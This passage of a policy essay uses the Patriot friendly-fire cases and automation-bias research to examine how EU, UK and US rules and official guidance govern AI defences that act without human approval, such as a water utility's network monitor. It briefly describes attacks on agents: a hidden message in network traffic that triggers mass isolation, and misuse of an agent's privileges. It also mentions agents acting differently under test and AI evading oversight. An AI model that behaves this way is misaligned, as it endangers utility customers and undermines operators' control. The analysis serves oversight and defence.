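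*Machine Failing* is right about the information available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But the British board found that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, which suggests that better training could have helped too. A crew that knew how often the software was wrong would have had a reason to use more of the minute it had to decide whether to fire.

More than 20 years later, the US Navy made a similar mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Its new watch crew did not know that the ship's IFF had malfunctioned, according to The Washington Times (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but nobody gave an order in the minutes that followed.

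### Experiments on trusting automated advice

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias". In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, which were always right, and others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and advised them. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When its advice contradicted the instruments, students followed the advice about 65% of the time. Mosier and other colleagues found similar mistakes among professional pilots, and more experienced pilots were no less prone to them.

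In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment closer to Patriot's task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators worse at supervising an AI defence.

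These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. In a 2025 observational study, Ronal Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 working security analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted it to explain technical data or help with their writing. They asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions. This is encouraging, but these analysts chose when to consult the model, whereas a Patriot crew, like an analyst who has to approve an agent's proposed action, starts from the machine's answer. The study also did not measure how often analysts accept a wrong answer.

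### What changed after 2003

After the second aircraft was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley says that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for a battery to get approval. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly approve each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the risk that a routine order to get ready will fire a missile. Crews also used examples like those from 2003 to learn to question the software's classifications.

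The British asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of IFF failure. These are simple ways to help a missile crew, because a pilot who knows that the IFF has failed can follow the procedures for aircraft without working IFF.

Hawley was still dissatisfied in 2017. The Army had not made training much longer, and it moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

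### The case against waiting for approval

Patriot's defenders can point to its record at its main task, stopping ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none of them did any damage. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and calls the missile defence as a whole a substantial success.

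Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* identifies Iraqi weapons of that war as short-range Ababil-100 and al Samoud missiles. Ignoring air resistance, a missile that travels 150 kilometres on the most efficient path is in the air for

√(2 × 150,000 / 9.8) ≈ 175 seconds

The battery can use only part of these three minutes, because the radar first has to find the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. A request for approval that passes through two headquarters could easily take up the rest. If approval came too late, the missile could get through, as a Scud did in 1991 when a timing error in a Patriot's software prevented an interception. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

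A human veto is therefore useful only if people stop wrong shots much more often than right ones. Let s be the chance that the crew stops a wrong shot and r the chance that it stops a right one. The two wrong shots in 2003 killed three people, or 1.5 each. Suppose that each of the nine missiles would have killed ten people if it had got through. The veto saves 2 × 1.5 × s lives and costs 9 × 10 × r, so it is worth having only if

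3s > 90r, or s > 30r

A crew that stops 90% of wrong shots can then stop at most 3% of right ones. The figure of ten deaths is invented, but a crew that stopped right and wrong shots at the same rate would have made things worse.

However, this calculation combines two kinds of target. Patriot fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, of which nine were real, and at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. The argument for speed is strong for ballistic missiles but much weaker for anti-radiation missiles, because the software's criteria for identifying them were too broad and a real one would mainly have threatened the battery itself. The same battery should have had different authority for different targets, even during one war.

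Hawley also accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that people cannot keep up. Such attacks are still a realistic danger. On 5 June 2026 Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain, according to CENTCOM (2026).

Armies could measure s and r before a war by planting false tracks among real-looking ones in exercises, without warning the crews, and counting how often the crews refuse each kind. If crews approve nearly every planted track, their veto gives almost no protection against false ones. The same test would work for analysts who approve the actions of an AI defence. Testers should repeat it after each update, because operators who have learned the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.

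### The US rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued its general policy on such systems, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, unlike the standby arrangement of 2003.

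The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, including those that protect manned bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for human control. These systems may fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people. A battery in automatic mode that guards a base against ballistic missiles fits this description well. But the exemption depends on the software classifying targets correctly, and the Tornado crew died because the software misclassified their aircraft as a missile.

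The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so its requirements do not cover the Army's network agents.

The rules may soon loosen. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and criticised the routine confusion of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

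NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. Officials insist that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Under the new doctrine, future operators would have to monitor AI systems, a job Hawley says people do very badly.

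Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks to American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He is right to worry about testing, but Patriot's tests and exercises had revealed some of its most serious faults before 2003. A revised directive would also need to give someone the power to keep a system out of service until its developers have fixed such faults.

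## What laws and official guidance require

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave out software that defends networks. Civilian laws cover more of this software, but each applies only to certain products, industries or purposes, so a single defence can fall under several laws or outside most of them.

A hypothetical water utility in the EU buys an AI monitor for the network connecting its pumps. If the monitor flags a pump's controller as taken over by an intruder, it cuts the controller off from the network without human approval, and the pump stops. The pump fills a tank of 3,000 cubic metres, and the town uses 500 cubic metres an hour. If the tank is full, staff have about six hours to correct a mistake before the taps run dry. By then, low pressure may also have let dirty water into the pipes.

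| Instrument | Who has to act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the monitor is high-risk | Mostly the supplier | Manage risks, keep logs, let people oversee and stop the monitor | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The supplier | Build a secure product, fix its flaws, report serious problems | 11 December 2027 (reporting: 11 September 2026) |
| NIS2 Directive | The utility | Manage cyber risks, report serious incidents | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
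| Joint guidance of 2025 and 2026 | Nobody | None, since the advice is voluntary | Does not apply |

### Whether the monitor counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that its supplier intends as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure from physical damage, or people from harm. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

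If the monitor only raised alarms, it would very probably be outside the category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, excludes an AI system that watches an electricity grid's communications for intruders, alerts security staff and works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. When the utility's monitor isolates a controller, it is neither alerting staff nor working independently of that equipment.

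A monitor that acts only against intruders could still be a safety component, even if its supplier argues that its only purpose is cybersecurity. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A monitor that wrongly stops a pump could do that. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on a field. Its supplier may only want to save chemicals, but the system could still harm people nearby.

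The draft guidelines give another reason to include the monitor. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists six safety functions from the guidelines, including controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. If the pump's controller also keeps the pressure within safe limits, a monitor that can cut off the controller arguably controls or supervises such a system. But the firm also reports that the guidelines exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity, and the 2026 amendment stresses that the supplier determines a system's intended purpose.

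The monitor is therefore probably high-risk, though a supplier could reasonably argue that it is not. The exclusion makes sense for software that can only monitor, but it has an odd result for software that can stop a pump. The Commission counts an AI sensor that monitors water pressure as a safety component, so the sensor could face stricter rules than the software that can shut the pump down.

The Commission's examples also leave the boundary unclear. They include an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not one that detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them. A supplier could describe many products either way.

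### What a high-risk label would change

If the monitor is high-risk, the Act requires its supplier to assess and reduce its risks, test its accuracy and make it keep logs. People must be able to override the monitor or stop it in a safe state, and the supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias. The utility must follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the monitor. But the Act does not require a person to approve each isolation.

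These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also explained that if a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

A supplier that sells its first monitor in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. For an AI system, how long this lasts depends largely on whether new model weights count as a significant design change. The recital on the grace period does not mention them. If they don't count, the monitor's behaviour could change completely without affecting its legal status. If they do, suppliers have a reason to delay improvements.

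### What the supplier owes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, whether or not they use AI. The European Union (2024) justified the Act partly by citing the expected rise in the number of connected devices and the effects of cyberattacks on consumers' health and safety. From December 2027 a supplier must design its product securely, repair vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates through a secure channel. It must normally support the product for at least five years. A utility's pump may last several times as long, so its monitor could become outdated while the pump is still in use.

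The Act also requires products to minimise harm to the availability of services that other devices provide. This is the closest EU law comes to a rule against wrongly isolating a pump, but it sets no limit on the number of wrong isolations.

An outside body must assess intrusion detection and prevention systems before sale. But under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own systems. If the monitor passes the outside cybersecurity assessment, it also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the assessment covers them. However, the assessor does not have to consider whether the monitor should be allowed to stop pumps.

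The reporting duties are already in force. Suppliers must give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a vulnerability in their product or a severe incident affects its security. These duties clearly cover an attack like the one on SolarWinds, but may not cover a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

A separate EU directive covers compensation. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it lets people who fall ill because of defective software claim against its maker without proving negligence. The utility can't use the directive to recover its own business losses, so it still depends on its contract for those. American courts are still deciding compensation in the CrowdStrike lawsuits.

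### What the utility owes under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for operators, covers most drinking-water suppliers with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. These suppliers must take security measures proportionate to their risks, including access control, backups, plans for keeping the service running and checks on their own suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be liable for breaches of the law. Many governments were late to pass the national laws that put NIS2 into effect.

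The utility must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month. Incidents include failures that no attacker caused, so if the monitor wrongly isolates the controller and the taps run dry, the utility will almost certainly have to report it. If staff reconnect the controller after 20 minutes, the town will have used only about 170 cubic metres from the tank and nobody will have noticed. The utility can report this near miss but doesn't have to.

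Without reports of near misses, regulators may not learn that a product tends to stop pumps until a stoppage causes a water shortage. Utilities below the size limit usually do not have to report even the shortage, although they are the least likely to have someone available overnight who can reconnect a pump.

### Advice on AI that controls physical equipment

Two sets of official guidance deal more directly with what the monitor may do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries, covers AI connected to physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

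The agencies also want operators to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. For example, the utility could let a simple float switch run the pump while the controller is disconnected. The utility should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before staff switch it off. Staff should also practise running the plant without the AI and checking the AI's output against other sensors, because they may otherwise forget how.

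Testing should start on equipment that serves no customers and become more realistic before the system goes into the live plant. The agencies tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events, which is the right comparison for a monitor that may encounter an attack once in several years. They also want contracts to require vendors to tell the utility what AI a product contains and to let it turn AI features off.

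One recommendation from CISA and its partners conflicts with automatic isolation. They prefer designs in which equipment sends data out to the AI monitor and the monitor has no permanent way in. This stops an intruder who has taken over the monitor from reaching the pumps, but it also stops the monitor from isolating a controller. The utility could put a separate device between the monitor and the controller that accepts only one command, "isolate for 30 minutes", and blocks a second one until someone has confirmed the first. Because the tank holds a six-hour supply, a false alarm would do little harm.

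### Advice on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The US agency CISA announced it on 1 May. Its general advice is that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that can stop a town's water pump, and much of what Britain's own Cyber Shield is meant to do.

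But the detailed advice assumes that some agents will do riskier work:

- **Privileges.** Each agent gets its own identity and the minimum access for its task, with temporary credentials for privileged actions. It must not be able to change its own privileges or write to its logs.
- **Human approval.** The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. High-impact actions always need it.
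- **Fallback.** In uncertain situations the agent stops and asks a person. Operators can return it to an earlier version that behaved well.
- **Testing.** The organisation starts with narrow access in a sandbox and widens it in stages. It takes autonomy away again after failures.

ASD's ACSC illustrates the danger of excessive privileges with the example of an agent that installs patches. Someone without permission to delete firewall logs asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does have permission, so it deletes the logs, including evidence that investigators would need. An attacker could exploit the utility's monitor in the same way, by hiding a message in network traffic that causes the monitor to isolate every controller.

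For decisions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest approval by several AI agents. This gives less protection if the agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during testing, so good results in a sandbox do not prove that the monitor will behave as safely at the plant.

Britain's NCSC has issued interim advice while it works on formal guidance. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the AI model. The NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, and leaving them on at night once the controls have worked. That is prudent for an experiment, but a defence that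 runs only in office hours cannot stop attacks at night.

In its summary of the joint guidance, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, for its access and for the consequences. Before connecting the agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who can stop it and make sure that person has the power and an incentive to do so.

None of this guidance is binding. CISA and its partners state that following their principles is voluntary, and ASD's ACSC and its partners accept no liability for losses from relying on their advice. The guidance may still gain some legal force indirectly, because NIS2 requires "appropriate" measures. A German or Dutch inspector could reasonably ask why a utility ignored principles that their own country's cyber agency had signed.

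### Britain's plans

Britain's 2018 network security regulations already apply to large water suppliers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to many companies that manage other organisations' IT or security, and such companies may run Cyber Shield's agents. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours.

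In October 2026 the government said it would consider strengthening the Bill and the regulations around it. The government wants to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from new risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. It thinks serious incidents involving AI agents could spread faster and further than existing emergency arrangements can handle. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are helping to work out how to respond.

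Qazinform adds that the government will examine ways of spotting and reporting serious incidents and near misses. Neither "consider" nor "examine" is a commitment, but mandatory reporting of near misses would go further than NIS2. Near misses would need a sensible definition, because if every false alarm counted, the detector described at the beginning would produce about 1,000 reports a day. A better rule would require reporting of any wrong action that affected physical equipment or an essential service, even if staff reversed it in time.

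### What binds American companies

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2. Electricity companies must meet reliability standards, and the Transportation Security Administration has imposed cybersecurity directives on important pipelines and railways since 2021. The government can also ban a supplier, as it did with Kaspersky.

American water utilities have much lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to review the assessment every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after states and water associations challenged it in court. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours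 once CISA's detailed rules take effect, but CISA missed the original October 2025 deadline for those rules. None of these laws limits what an AI monitor may do to a pump without approval.

### What no instrument covers

EU law requires suppliers to fix vulnerabilities quickly, but it does not require them to send updates to a few customers first. The Cyber Resilience Act makes automatic security updates the default for many products, though a recital exempts products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interrupt operations. A water utility can therefore probably insist on choosing when to update.

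But those provisions concern repairs to the product itself. A new detection rule, such as the one that crashed Falcon, describes an attack and usually repairs nothing. The most direct requirement to release detection rules in stages seems to be Microsoft's condition for security suppliers, a private agreement that applies only to Windows.

No legal instrument authorises a defence to act across borders either. Suppose the monitor's supplier has analysts in Poland who see attackers reaching the utility's pumps in Germany through a hacked server at a Czech hospital. The contract can allow the analysts to isolate the German controllers, but they have no right to interfere with the Czech server. NIS2 created networks through which governments exchange warnings and coordinate in a crisis, and regulators can ask one another for help, but none of these arrangements can authorise the analysts to act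 on the hospital's server within minutes. The AI Act also does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which are the systems most likely to act across borders.

Independent audits of response authority are also missing, although there are related checks. An outside body checks the monitor's cybersecurity before sale. Under NIS2, regulators can have an independent body audit the utility's security, and they supervise large operators more closely than medium-sized ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. But nobody has to check whether the monitor isolates the right pumps, at the right threshold and for a safe length of time.

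Such an audit would not be difficult to design. The auditor could replay a year of the utility's network data, add staged attacks and count how often the monitor would have wrongly stopped a pump. The auditor would then have staff reconnect a pump on a test system at night and check whether they finished well within six hours.

The result would not stay valid for long. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that EU rules focus too much on approving products before they enter the market. An agent that passes today may behave less safely next month, after it has encountered new data or gained new tools. They want continuous monitoring, limits on what agents may do, and ways to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. The monitor should therefore be audited again after major updates and whenever its powers expand.

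### Whether new duties would slow urgent defence

More duties would take up defenders' time. Csernatoni and Pawlak think that a European approach built mainly on regulation, resilience and responding after an incident will struggle against attacks at machine speed. Others could conclude from this that Europe needs fewer rules, although Csernatoni and Pawlak also propose new ones. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties partly because compliance proved more burdensome than expected.

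If the supplier updated the monitor's model monthly and each version needed a ten-day assessment, customers would spend a third of the time on an outdated model. Suppliers might also remove the isolation function to stay outside the high-risk category. The utility would then get only an alarm at 2 a.m., and perhaps nobody would be awake to act on it. Small suppliers would find the paperwork hardest, which could leave utilities dependent on a few large ones.

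Most of the existing duties, however, do not slow the response to an attack. The supplier writes its risk assessment and builds the stop control long before an attack starts, and the warning due to the authorities within 24 hours need not take long to prepare. The guidance on human approval also leaves room for short, reversible actions, because it recommends that operators classify actions by impact and reversibility.

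The main conflict arises when a supplier wants to change the monitor during an attack. A rule that helps it recognise a new kind of malware should go out within hours, after a brief staged release. Allowing the monitor to also isolate the chlorine pumps needs more caution, because a mistake could make the water unsafe. The AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems describe certain changes in advance, so that these need no new assessment later. A supplier could use this to prepare an emergency setting that only the utility can switch on and that gives the monitor wider powers for a few hours.
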